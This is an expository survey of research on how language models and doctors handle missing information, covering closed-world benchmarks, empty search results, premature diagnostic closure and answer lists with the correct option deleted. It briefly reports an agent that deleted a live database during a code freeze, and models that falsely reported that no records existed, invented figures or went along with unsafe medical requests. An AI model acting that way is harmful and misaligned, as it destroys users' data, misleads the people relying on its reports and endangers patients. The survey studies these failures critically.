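1. It applies the rules to the facts until nothing new follows. If the statement is now among the facts, the answer is "true".
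2. Otherwise, if the statement is among the explicit negative facts, the answer is "false".
3. Otherwise the statement is missing. The answer is "unknown" under the open-world rule and "false" under the closed-world rule. Under the local rule, it is "false" if the prompt lists that kind of fact as complete, and "unknown" if not.

In one scenario, Service F has passed its unit tests. A service may deploy to production if it has passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. The record contains nothing about approval for Service F. The model must judge the statement "Service F may deploy to production":

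| Rule in the prompt | Kinds of fact listed as complete | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open world | None | Unknown |
| Closed world | All five kinds in the scenario | False |
| Local closed world | Deployment approval and permission to deploy | False |

The answer depends on the local list including permission to deploy. If approval alone were complete, we would know that Service F lacked approval, but the answer would still be "unknown", because the deployment rule gives one way to get permission and there might be others.

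The benchmark has 320 scenarios, each with three versions, for a total of 960 instances. In the 192 core scenarios, the correct answer depends on the rule. The other 128 are controls, in which the statement follows from the facts or is explicitly negated, so the answer is the same under all three rules.

A model could do fairly well by ignoring the rule. If it always treated missing facts as unknown, it would get all 384 control instances right, along with all 192 open-world versions of the core scenarios and half of the 192 local ones. That is 672 out of 960, or 70%. For this reason, Belardinelli and colleagues also count how many scenarios a model gets right in all three versions. They call this share core switch accuracy when they calculate it for the core scenarios alone, and the model that ignores the rule scores 0% on it. (They report 90% overall accuracy for a second strategy of this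 kind, which must be a mistake. A model that never gets all three versions of a core scenario right can score at most 80% overall.)

### Models that left the world open

The six models came from DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta. These are their average results over three runs:

| Model | Overall accuracy | Core switch accuracy | Local rule: missing fact should be "false" | Local rule: missing fact should be "unknown" |
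|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.86% | 99.31% | 99.65% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.59% | 78.47% | 56.95% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.61% | 77.43% | 62.15% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.31% | 68.75% | 49.65% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 80.38% | 27.60% | 31.60% | 31.25% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.18% | 18.23% | 4.51% | 52.43% |

Overall accuracy ranged from 71.18% to 99.86%, and core switch accuracy from 18.23% to 99.31%. Llama 4 Scout's overall accuracy was barely higher than a model would get by ignoring the rule.

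Under the local rule, Mistral Medium and the two DeepSeek models often answered "unknown" when the prompt had told them that the record was complete. This accounts for about 41 of the 42 mistakes Mistral Medium made in an average run. None of the three made the opposite mistake of reading a missing record as "no" for a kind of fact that the prompt had left open. Mistral Small and Llama 4 Scout made both kinds of mistake, sometimes answering "false" where the prompt had left the answer open.

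Llama 4 Maverick's nearly perfect score makes it unlikely that confusing prompts or wrong labels caused the other models' errors. Belardinelli and colleagues also repeated the test with more randomness in the models' output. Overall accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for four of the six models, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's core switch accuracy fell from 77% to 61%.

### From answers to decisions

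Three extensions of the benchmark tested whether the same errors also affect decisions. In Ask/Act, the model must approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. When a complete record contained no entry, so the model should have denied the request, Mistral Medium and the DeepSeek models asked for more information in 21% to 23% of cases. Mistral Small did so in 39%, Llama 4 Scout in 46% and Llama 4 Maverick in none. In the deployment example, this would mean asking whether Service F had approval after learning that the list of approvals was complete and Service F was not on it.

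SourceScope gives the model one source that is complete for certain kinds of fact and another that is incomplete. The model must judge the statement, choose the right source and say how it treated the missing fact. Mistral Medium judged 92% of the statements correctly but got all three parts right in only 79% of cases. DeepSeek V4 Flash treated a gap in the incomplete source as a "no" in about 30% of the relevant cases, although it never made that mistake under the local rule in the main test. In an argument by elimination, treating a gap as a "no" is more dangerous than excessive caution because it can rule out the true hypothesis.

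ClosureShift changes which information counts as complete during a conversation. At first none of it does, then all of it does, and then only a shorter list of facts does. Most models correctly switched from "unknown" to "false" after the first change. After the second, "false" was still correct in half of the conversations, because the shorter list still covered the statement. In those conversations, Llama 4 Scout went back to "unknown" 97% of the time, Mistral Small 79% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 4%.

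All of these tests measure whether a model follows a stated rule. Every prompt specifies which kinds of fact are complete, so a perfect score doesn't show that a model would notice an unstated assumption, or check whether a log was complete before relying on it. Belardinelli and colleagues generated the scenarios from templates, and the models did not use real tools. They also tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

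### Exceptions that must survive missing facts

A related 2026 test included models from those three companies. In *ABD*, Batzoglou gave eleven models 600 puzzles about default rules, which hold unless something is an exception. In each puzzle, the model sees several small worlds of about ten objects each and must write one formula that picks out the exceptions in all of them. Calling everything an exception would always work, so the score also depends on how few exceptions the formula creates.

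To illustrate, take the default rule "every employee has a manager", and suppose that the records list no manager for Dana. The benchmark has three ways of treating such a gap:

- **Full observation:** anything not listed is false. Dana has no manager and must be an exception.
- **Partial observation:** some facts are marked as unknown, and the formula has to work for at least one way of filling them in. If Dana's manager is unknown, Dana may have one and need not be an exception.
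- **Skeptical observation:** the formula has to work for every way of filling in the unknown facts. Dana may have no manager, so the formula must allow for that.

Batzoglou also tried each formula on five new worlds. Each cell shows how often the formulas worked on all the original worlds, and then how often they worked on all the new ones:

| Model | Full | Partial | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|---|
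| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% → 87% | 98% → 51% | 99% → 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 99% → 87% | 97% → 68% | 98% → 52% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96% → 88% | 95% → 85% | 96% → 69% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 96% → 85% | 96% → 85% | 96% → 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76% → 18% | 86% → 25% | 94% → 33% |

GPT-5.4 created the fewest unnecessary exceptions on the original worlds, about 0.4 per world compared with 1.0 to 1.6 for the other four models. But its working formulas averaged 66 symbols, while the other models' averaged 11 to 15. Many of its formulas seem to have described the particular objects it had seen instead of a general pattern.

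For four of these models, formulas failed on new worlds most often under skeptical observation. This doesn't prove that the treatment of missing facts caused the failures, because the three versions use different puzzles and two of the default rules appear only in the skeptical version. ClosureBench isolates the effect better because it keeps the facts the same and changes only the rule for missing facts. ABD adds a test of whether an explanation that fits incomplete records also holds in new cases.

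### Supplying the missing premise

Sometimes a reasoner can fill a gap without deciding whether to read it as "unknown" or "false". Mo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World LLM Logical Reasoning*, built a system called OpenIKLR for problems whose premises leave out common knowledge. For example, it receives the premise that a nail is made of iron, and must decide whether the nail can conduct electricity:

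1. A language model translates the problem into logical symbols.
2. A logic solver, a program that searches for formal proofs, fails to reach the conclusion.
3. The language model suggests a missing premise, "iron can conduct electricity". The solver fails again, because nothing connects the nail's behaviour to its material.
4. The language model adds "objects conduct electricity if they are made of conductive material", and the solver finds a proof.
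5. The language model checks whether the added premises are true in the real world.

To test the system, Mo and colleagues took two sets of logic problems, Multi-LogiEval and FOLIO, and removed premises that GPT-4.1 had classified as common sense or real-world knowledge. In the hardest versions, 90% of the problems were incomplete. This is how often three methods using GPT-5 got the right answer on them:

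| Method | Multi-LogiEval | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|
| LINC, which translates the problem for a logic solver | 15% | 21% |
| Step-by-step reasoning by the model alone | 53% | 80% |
| OpenIKLR | 67% | 84% |

Mo and colleagues explain that methods such as LINC often return "Unknown" or "False" because the solver lacks a premise that a person would supply without noticing.

A language model supplying a premise to complete a proof can easily produce a false one. In OpenIKLR, when the solver accepted the first set of suggested premises, the fact check rejected it about 80% of the time. By the fourth attempt, it still rejected 44% of the accepted sets. The fact check is also a language model's judgement, and OpenIKLR has no other protection against false premises.

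The method also depends on the missing premise being common knowledge. A language model may well have learned in training that iron conducts electricity, but an agent has to look at a record to find out whether Service F has deployment approval.

### When a search comes back empty

An empty search result can mean that the thing does not exist, that the source doesn't cover it, that the lookup failed, or that the source interpreted the query incorrectly. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for designing business agents, requires a system to label a successful search with no matches differently from a failed one. An agent that ignores the difference might report that a facility has no spare capacity because the facility's database timed out. Even a successful search with no matches counts as a "no" only if the source's coverage is good enough.

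Labels can't solve the problem if the source gives no sign that anything went wrong. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found this behaviour in commercial online services that agents use. One people-search service returned 28,417 results for a search with the job level "vp". The same search with "vice_president" returned no results and no error message. An agent could easily conclude that companies of the size searched for have no vice presidents.

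Li and colleagues gave twelve language models ordinary search tasks on live services, worded without the terms those services use. Of the 192 complete runs, 94 ended with an empty result. In 41% of those 94, the model falsely told the user that no matching records existed, and in 28% it did so without hedging. In another 12%, it invented a figure. The model tried a different search term in only 11 of the 94 runs, and none of these attempts succeeded. One model tried "information security", then "security", then "cybersecurity", but the service didn't accept any of them.

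Most of the answers included some hedging, so the models usually did not state false negatives with full confidence. When Li and colleagues added the accepted terms to the machine-readable description of the search tool, empty results caused by a wrong department name fell from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. They disclose an affiliation with the company whose platform they used to reach the services.

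They also suggest that agents repeat an empty search without the filter. That would show whether the service has any records, but it would return results whether the filter was misunderstood or matched nothing. It would be better to use the same filter to search for someone who is certainly in the database. If that search also comes back empty, the filter is probably at fault.

An incident at the software company Replit may have involved the same mistake, with worse consequences. Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database during a code freeze, when it was not supposed to change anything. When questioned, the agent wrote that it had panicked in response to empty queries. Its explanation is weak evidence about the cause, because a model's later account of its behaviour may be wrong, and we can't tell from "panicked" what it took the empty results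 to mean.

Other agents disregard empty results. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) took a collection of Wikipedia articles, removed the passages needed to answer certain factual questions, and had the search tool return an empty list for those questions. On their two sets of questions, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 86% and 97% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 25% and 72% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined only 2% and 3% of the time.

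Sonnet 5.5 and the stronger Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory, even when the tool returned a message saying it had found nothing reliable. With that message, they answered 39% of the questions correctly without any supporting passage. Relying on memory may be reasonable for facts from Wikipedia, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a customer is entitled to a refund.

In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 43 tasks that each called for a single action, and made one decisive record unavailable in each task. Three agents still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of the tasks. An explicit warning that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect. The researchers can't tell whether the agents took the missing record to mean that there was no problem or paid no attention to its absence.

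One of the three agents used DeepSeek V4 Flash, which in ClosureBench had often asked for more information when the record was already complete. When a decisive record was missing, this agent still acted in 23 of the 43 tasks. The two tests differ in many ways, but they suggest that a model's caution in a written exercise poorly predicts how it will treat a missing record when it has tools and a task to complete.

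## When diagnosis stops too soon

If the engineer stops checking too soon, the website stays down for longer, but a doctor who does the same may treat a patient for the wrong disease. Doctors call their list of possible explanations for a patient's symptoms a differential diagnosis. They draw it up from the patient's history and an examination, then order tests whose results should differ depending on which disease is present. Some results rule a disease out and others only make it less likely, so most diagnosis mixes elimination with inference to the best explanation. Doctors also usually want at least one finding that supports the diagnosis they settle on.

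### Diagnosis of exclusion

A diagnosis of exclusion lacks that supporting finding. Doctors make one purely by elimination, when no test can confirm a disease and they have ruled out everything else they think could cause the symptoms. If they have missed a disease or wrongly excluded one, nothing about the remaining diagnosis will reveal the mistake. The name of the disease may also mean little more than "these symptoms, with no other cause found". The diagnosis is then a catch-all hypothesis that predicts nothing a doctor could check.

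Patients with irritable bowel syndrome have abdominal pain with diarrhoea, constipation or both, but no visible damage to the bowel. Doctors long diagnosed it by elimination, first testing for bowel cancer, inflammatory bowel disease, coeliac disease and infections. The testing had no natural end, because there was always another rare disease to exclude.

In 1978 Adrian Manning and colleagues identified symptoms that were more common in irritable bowel syndrome than in other bowel diseases, and expert panels later developed formal criteria. The 2016 version requires pain on at least one day a week, on average, over the previous three months. The pain must also be linked to two of three things: bowel movements, a change in how often they occur, and a change in the form of the stool. Doctors still look for alarm signs, such as bleeding or unexplained weight loss, and order more tests if they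 find any.

Luise Begtrup and colleagues compared the two approaches in a Danish trial published in 2013. Their 302 patients were aged 18 to 50, met an earlier version of the criteria and had no alarm signs. Half had only two blood tests before the diagnosis, while the rest had more blood tests, a stool test for parasites, and an examination of the lower bowel with tissue samples. A year later the first group's quality of life was no worse, and their diagnosis had cost less. Nobody in either group turned out to have cancer, inflammatory bowel disease or coeliac disease.

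Only about 150 patients had the full set of tests, so the true rate of serious disease could be as high as about 2% even though the tests found none. The doctors also still relied partly on elimination, since they had already set aside patients with alarm signs. But the positive criteria gave them a reason to believe the diagnosis even if they hadn't thought of every other disease.

### A hundred diagnostic errors

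Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, examined how doctors come to miss the right diagnosis. They collected 100 errors from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospital quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety of the errors had injured the patient, and 33 patients had died. The researchers read the records, interviewed the clinicians where they could, and sorted the causes into three groups:

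- **No-fault:** errors for which neither the clinician nor the organisation was to blame.
- **System-related:** problems with procedures, teamwork, communication and the like.
- **Cognitive:** mistakes in the clinician's knowledge, data gathering or reasoning.

Seven cases involved only no-fault causes. In the other 93, the researchers counted 548 system-related or cognitive factors, almost six per case. System-related factors contributed to 65 of the 100 errors and cognitive factors to 74, so 46 involved both. The most common single cause was premature closure, or settling on a diagnosis too early, while lack of knowledge was uncommon.

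Later studies found similar patterns. In *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*, doctors looked back on their own mistakes and considered ten types of bias. They most often chose anchoring (clinging to a first impression), premature closure, and availability bias (favouring whatever comes easily to mind). *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* also lists premature closure among the most common errors.

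Both of those studies began with known errors, so they can't show how common errors are. Researchers in Switzerland instead reviewed the records of 347 hospital patients from 2022, taken in random order. According to *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, 52 of them, or 15%, had experienced at least one diagnostic error, and 43 of those were harmed. In 40 of the 52 cases, a contributing factor was that the doctors had not considered the correct diagnosis. In 31, they had not ordered appropriate tests.

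The Swiss figures suggest that incomplete lists are a large part of the problem, but we can't tell from them why the lists were incomplete. A doctor may leave out a disease because they never learned about it, or may know it well but stop before thinking of it.

### Does "premature closure" explain anything?

Whether a doctor closed a case too early depends on what the right diagnosis turned out to be. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* quotes a definition of diagnostic error as a diagnosis that is delayed, wrong or missed "as judged from the eventual appreciation of more definitive information". When a doctor settles quickly on the right answer, colleagues are more likely to call it expertise. Dhaliwal (2017), in *Premature closure?*, therefore urged caution about calling a diagnosis "premature closure".

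The label can be accurate without explaining the error, because almost anyone who gives a wrong answer has stopped before reaching the right one. To show that early stopping causes errors, researchers would also have to count how often doctors stop early and are right. Suppose doctors settle on the first plausible diagnosis in 80% of all cases, and are wrong 10% of the time whether or not they stop early. In a collection of 100 errors, about 80 would involve early stopping, even though stopping early did not make errors more likely.

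Knowing the outcome also affects whether experts see bias in a diagnosis. Laura Zwaan and colleagues (2017) asked physicians with an interest in diagnostic error to look for biases in written cases. The physicians found about twice as many when the ending implied that the diagnosis was wrong, and they hardly agreed on which biases were present.

Research cited in the endocrinology study suggests that weak diagnostic skills, such as difficulty interpreting scans, can also lead to premature closure. A doctor who misreads a scan has no reason to keep looking, and advice to keep an open mind would not help them read it correctly.

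Early stopping may still be harmful. To find out, we need to know what the doctor would have concluded by continuing, which an old medical record does not show. With a language model, researchers can run the same case again, prevent the model from stopping, and see what it concludes.

### Models that must ask for tests

Most medical tests of language models provide all the relevant findings at once, so a model can't fail by ending its investigation too early. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models that had to gather the information themselves. A blood-cancer specialist wrote 20 difficult cases, and other specialists reviewed them. Each case had three rounds: a first visit, the first days in hospital, and the final characterisation of the disease. On each turn, the model could request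 one piece of information or commit to a diagnosis and treatment plan.

| Round | Average requests | Share of available information obtained | Diagnoses fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First visit | 7.5 | 57% | 49% |
| In hospital | 4.2 | 57% | 45% |
| Final characterisation | 1.8 | 26% | 42% |

In the last round, models often didn't read genetic results that would have determined the treatment. Overall scores ranged from 40% for Llama 3.3 70B to 68% for Claude Opus 4.6. The score combined the diagnosis, the list of alternatives and the treatment plan, and every model did worst on the alternatives.

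Models that obtained more of the available information scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. The extra information probably helped, but stronger models may just be better at both choosing tests and interpreting them. Correct diagnoses fell as models learned more, but the required answers also became more specific. "Acute leukaemia" could earn full marks in the first round, while the last round required the exact subtype and risk category. Many answers that lost marks named the right disease without enough detail, so the fall doesn't show that the models got worse.

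Kimi K2 Thinking completely missed acute leukaemia in a 78-year-old man who had septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and had also been getting more tired and losing his appetite. It diagnosed septic shock caused by pneumonia on its first turn, without requesting any tests. A blood count would have shown immature white cells and severe shortages of normal blood cells. The model included a blood count in its plan for managing the patient but didn't wait for the result before giving its diagnosis. Twenty-two of the other models recognized acute leukaemia in that round.

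Pneumonia was a reasonable explanation for the shock, and the emergency treatment the model proposed was appropriate. But the model stopped at the first explanation that fitted. The instructions had said that the cases concerned blood diseases, which strongly suggested that pneumonia did not fully explain the case.

Braitsch and colleagues looked for errors like this in the written reasoning of the 17 models that showed it in full. They found 93 errors across 89 of 1,008 evaluations (8.8%). The most common were premature closure, anchoring and search satisficing (ending a search after finding one plausible explanation). Ten of the errors were of high severity, and none was in the most serious category.

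The 89 labelled errors are few for models that so often fell short of a fully correct diagnosis, partly because the count left out incomplete investigations and missed findings, which the researchers measured separately. Stopping too soon could therefore have caused many failures that aren't among the 89.

The researchers tried to avoid hindsight by judging each error on the information available to the model at the time. However, Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the errors, and it clearly had access to the correct diagnoses, because many of its explanations compare the model's reasoning with them. The researchers checked a sample of 50 evaluations. They compare the models' failures with those of inexperienced doctors, but no doctors took the test.

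### Stopping errors and knowledge errors

In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring what a model would have concluded if it had continued. They turned each of 1,050 published case reports into a sequence of about 26 findings. The model sees ten possible diagnoses and then one finding per turn. After each finding, it must either wait for the next or give a final answer.

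For each case, the researchers marked the first point at which the evidence singled out the right diagnosis. One patient, a 56-year-old man, had been losing hearing in one ear for a year. He had once had surgery on that ear, and doctors found thick brown fluid and debris in it. These findings fitted several diseases, including an ordinary build-up of fluid. The ninth finding, from a microscope, showed a tangle of branching fungal threads, which left a fungus ball in the middle ear as the only possible diagnosis. An answer given before then would have been premature, even if it was correct.

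The researchers kept a case only if three AI models agreed exactly on where this point fell. Five graduate students with medical backgrounds then checked 200 cases and, by majority vote, judged 94% of them accurate.

All nine models tested often answered at the wrong time. The table shows results for six of them. The last column covers only the cases in which the model had answered too early, and compares its original accuracy with its accuracy when the researchers blocked any answer before the evidence was sufficient:

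| Model | Answered too early | Never answered | Accuracy on early cases: original → early answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 0% | 10% → 56% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37% | 9% | 47% → 83% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 18% | 33% → 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 25% | 37% | 37% → 69% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17% | 31% | 46% → 77% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16% | 34% | 46% → 80% |

Across all nine models, blocking early answers raised accuracy on these cases by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points. Only 1.9% to 6.2% of the cases went from right to wrong.

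In a related experiment, Feng and colleagues took the cases in which a model had answered too early and been wrong. In a new conversation that left out the earlier answer, they gave the model the evidence up to the point where it was sufficient for a diagnosis, and measured the probability it gave each of the ten diagnoses. The right diagnosis ranked first in 49.2% to 78.4% of these cases, depending on the model.

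Those cases were stopping errors, in which the model knew enough to recognize the disease but answered before seeing the evidence it needed. In the remaining 21.6% to 50.8%, it still preferred a wrong diagnosis when the evidence should have been sufficient, which points to a problem with its knowledge or reasoning, or occasionally to a badly placed mark. More medical training might help with these cases, but stopping errors call for a better rule about when to answer. Old hospital records rarely let researchers separate the two, because nobody can show the doctor the next test result with no memory of the first conclusion.

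Letting models reason at length before each decision made them answer too early more often. Seven models had an optional reasoning mode, and with it switched on they answered too early in 94% to 99.7% of cases. DeepSeek V4 Flash's rate of early answers rose from 25% to 97%, and its accuracy fell from 71% to 29%.

Feng and colleagues also rearranged the findings that came before the sufficient point, without changing any of them, and between 29% and 53% of final outcomes changed. Excluding the same nine diseases in any order leaves the same possibilities, but the order matters when a model answers before it has seen all the exclusions.

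Simply telling a model to wait longer would not solve the problem, because the models in the table that least often answered too early were also among the most likely never to answer. The blocking experiment worked because the researchers knew when there was enough evidence, but a doctor with a real patient does not know this.

Feng and colleagues therefore built a system that works without this information. It looks up findings that distinguish similar diseases, has the model propose a diagnosis, and makes a separate call to the model to check whether the patient's findings support that diagnosis over the alternatives. The system gives the answer only if the check succeeds and quotes the findings exactly. Accuracy rose for all five models tested. Claude Opus 4.8 improved the most, from 34% to 85%, but mainly because it had originally given no answer in 60% of cases. It answered too early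 about as often as before.

The design also makes one part of diagnosis artificially easy, because the right answer is always among the ten candidates. The instructions call the task "closed-set" and tell the model to answer once the evidence has ruled out every other listed diagnosis. This is an argument by elimination, and the researchers guarantee its premise that the list is complete. Hospital doctors have no such guarantee, and in most of the Swiss errors the doctors had not considered the right diagnosis at all. A model could learn when to stop in this test and still fail when the right diagnosis is missing from its list, as it is when researchers remove the right answer from medical exam questions.

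### Patients with more than one disease

The instruction to answer when one candidate is left also assumes that the patient has only one disease. Older patients in particular often have several. In one of the blood-cancer cases, an 81-year-old man had myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, and a second marrow disease caused by earlier treatment. GLM 4.7 identified the myeloma but missed the second disease. Its reasoning mentioned requesting the man's treatment history, then concluded that the model should probably answer with the information it had.

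If a patient has two of the diseases on a list, a doctor who eliminates diseases until one remains will wrongly exclude at least one of the two. The doctor should instead assess each disease separately. A confirmed disease may explain some of the symptoms and so weaken the case for another, but it doesn't rule the other out.

*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this. The researchers built artificial patients with one to four conditions, using a decision guide for treating children and a collection of synthetic medical records. Each patient also had one or two complaints unrelated to any of the conditions, as real patients often do. One model played the doctor and could ask another, playing the patient, up to 20 questions. The doctor model then had to pick out all of the patient's conditions from a list, without knowing how many the patient had.

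None of the six models named exactly the right set in more than 10% of interviews. These are the results for two of them on the patients from the synthetic records, first when the model received the whole record and then when it had to ask:

| Number of conditions | GPT-5.6: whole record → interview | Gemini 3.8 Flash: whole record → interview |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30% → 27% | 76% → 22% |
| Two | 10% → 6% | 23% → 8% |
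| Three | 4% → 0% | 4% → 1% |
| Four | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The records contained enough information for a simple statistical classifier, trained for the task, to recover between 79% and 99% of the sets. Exact agreement is a harsh standard, since a model that finds every condition but adds a wrong one gets no credit. But scoring only the most likely diagnosis is too generous, because the model gets credit for naming any one of the patient's conditions, which is easier when the patient has more of them.

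In another experiment, Kesmen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 interview patients with two equally severe conditions and opened each interview with symptoms of one of them. The model found that condition about twice as often as the other, although it had instructions not to stop at one diagnosis. When the opening also included symptoms shared by both conditions, it found the other condition in 51% of cases instead of 37%, but named both in only 32%, up from 27%.

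The researchers suggest that the models treat diagnoses as mutually exclusive, so that support for one must count against another. That assumption was correct in the example of the three guns, because only one gun fired the cartridge, but it is wrong for a child who has both pneumonia and an ear infection.

Forcing GPT-5.6 to use all 20 questions didn't help much. Its working list held an average of 1.4 correct diagnoses for patients with three conditions, and most of the diagnoses it added were wrong. Waiting brought large gains in the study by Feng and colleagues, but there the next finding arrived whatever the model did, and the decisive one was sure to come. In *CLIMB* the model had to choose its own questions, and it kept asking about the condition it already suspected, so the extra questions did little to reveal the others.

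### Would a doctor notice what the AI left out?

A doctor using one of these systems could in principle add a diagnosis missing from its list. But the Stanford doctors in the experiment on support theory paid less attention to diseases that the list didn't name, which is some reason to doubt that doctors would do this. The most direct test would be to give doctors the same cases with a complete AI list, an AI list missing the right diagnosis, or no list, and count how often they reach the right answer.

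In 2004 Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Readers who used the software missed more of the cancers it had failed to mark than readers who worked without it. A likely explanation is that they took the absence of a mark as a sign that there was nothing to find, which is a closed-world reading of the software's output.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested how AI advice affected the diagnoses of 457 American hospital clinicians. The clinicians read about patients with sudden breathing failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. They were right 73% of the time without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased model, for example one that diagnosed pneumonia whenever the patient was at least 80, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the biased model also showed which parts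 of the X-ray had influenced it, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points.

These clinicians saw misleading advice about three named conditions, not a list that left out the right one. They could have rejected it from the evidence in front of them, but often didn't. Noticing an omission may be harder, because the clinician also has to think of the missing disease.

A written explanation may not make doctors more alert to an AI's mistakes. Braitsch and colleagues cite research by Oskar Wysocki and colleagues in which AI explanations increased health professionals' over-reliance on the system. In their own study, 91% of the reasoning they assessed met a published threshold for high-quality clinical reasoning. Models with better reasoning scores tended to be more accurate, but a doctor who read only the reasoning would often have found a convincing case for an incomplete or wrong diagnosis.

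## What models do when no listed answer is right

A doctor may not notice that an AI system has left the right diagnosis off its list. Researchers have also tested the reverse, where a person gives a language model a list without the right answer and the model must detect the omission.

Suppose an exam question lists Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars as options for the planet closest to the Sun. A student who can rule out the last three can safely choose Mercury, because of the unstated assumption that one option is right. If the examiner deletes Mercury, a student who rules out Earth and Mars will settle on Venus. The deletion makes this completeness premise false but changes nothing else in the question. The test is fair only if the student can also leave the question blank, which is the exam version of abstention.

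The examiner could instead replace Mercury with "none of the above". This is a different test, because the list is complete again and the student can see from the new option that the other answers might all be wrong. If the examiner only removes Mercury, the student has to think of that possibility unaided.

### Medical questions with the answer deleted

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, ran the deletion test on five models. They took 500 questions from MedQA, written in the style of the American medical licensing exam, and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on medical schools across Africa. They left half of each set intact, deleted the right answer from the other half, and shuffled the two halves together. They told the models to choose the best answer, or to abstain if no option was appropriate.

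The table shows how often each model chose one of the remaining options after the right one had gone, first with these basic instructions and then with an added safety rule:

| Model | MedQA: basic → safety rule | AfriMed-QA: basic → safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 53% → 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 68% → 47% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 73% → 34% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 74% → 48% |
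| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 82% → 66% |

The safety rule required a model to abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct. It lowered the average from about 70% to about 48% on both sets. Grok 3 improved the most, but it also got fewer of the intact questions right, so part of its improvement came from abstaining more often overall. The other four models lost an average of only one percentage point on the intact questions.

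Some of the "wrong" choices may have been defensible. Medical exams often ask for the most appropriate next step, and when that step is removed, the second best may be a reasonable answer. In an earlier study, *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the right answer in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers" and had a clinician check that this was now correct. They kept 68. Handler and colleagues describe no such check. If 32% of their altered questions also had a defensible answer left, and the models always chose it, a failure rate of 70% overall would still mean about 56% on the rest.

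Handler and colleagues also tested the models on health conversations with no list of options. A model failed if it gave confident or specific advice when it should have asked for details, expressed doubt or sent the patient to a doctor. On average, the models failed on 30% of 861 questions. But 250 of those questions contained enough information for a direct answer, which never counted as a failure, so the rate on the other 611 was about 42%. The models did worst when a question lacked important details but didn't sound dangerous, failing 73% to 96% of the time. When it sounded urgent, they failed 5% to 36% of the time.

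Physicians wrote another 191 queries to draw out unsafe answers. One described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asked for notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the plan, but Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. On average, the models gave inappropriate answers to 78% of these queries, and to about 65% with a safety prompt. On the ordinary conversations, a similar prompt lowered each model's failure rate by only 4 to 8 percentage points.

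GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, also produced the main scores for the conversations, though a second AI judge mostly agreed with it. Of the five models, Claude Opus 4.7 was the most likely to choose an invalid option in the exam questions and the least likely to give in to the physicians' queries. A model's caution in one format is therefore a poor predictor of its caution in the other.

### Tests of newer models

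Two studies from October 2026 tested some of the stronger models released since these five. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, also addressed a gap in the medical test, where a model might have chosen a wrong option because it had never known the right one. They started with 1,118 maths questions with ten options each, excluding any where another option might also be right. For each model, they took the questions it had answered correctly in all of several runs, deleted the right option, and asked again. They told the models to abstain if no option was valid, and that a wrong choice would lose them a point.

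Even on questions they had reliably solved, the nine models chose an invalid option between 8.6% and 45.5% of the time. GPT-5 did so 10.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 19.4%, although both had scored above 96% on the original questions. Qwen3-8B had the lowest rate, but almost a quarter of its responses were unusable. The error is probably easier to avoid in maths, because a model that calculates an answer of 17 can check whether 17 is listed. GPT-5-mini chose an invalid option 12.8% of the time in maths and 42.2% of the time on a smaller set of questions from many subjects.

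Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested the most recent models. They used 194 questions based on findings in Arctic research papers. Each question had four possible answers and the option "I abstain from answering". In a second version they replaced the right answer with another wrong one. The first column of figures in this table is a calculation from their published scores:

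| Model | Chose the right answer when listed | Abstained, right answer listed | Abstained, right answer replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31% | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40% | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 57% | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
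| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 52% | 0.0% | 1.5% |

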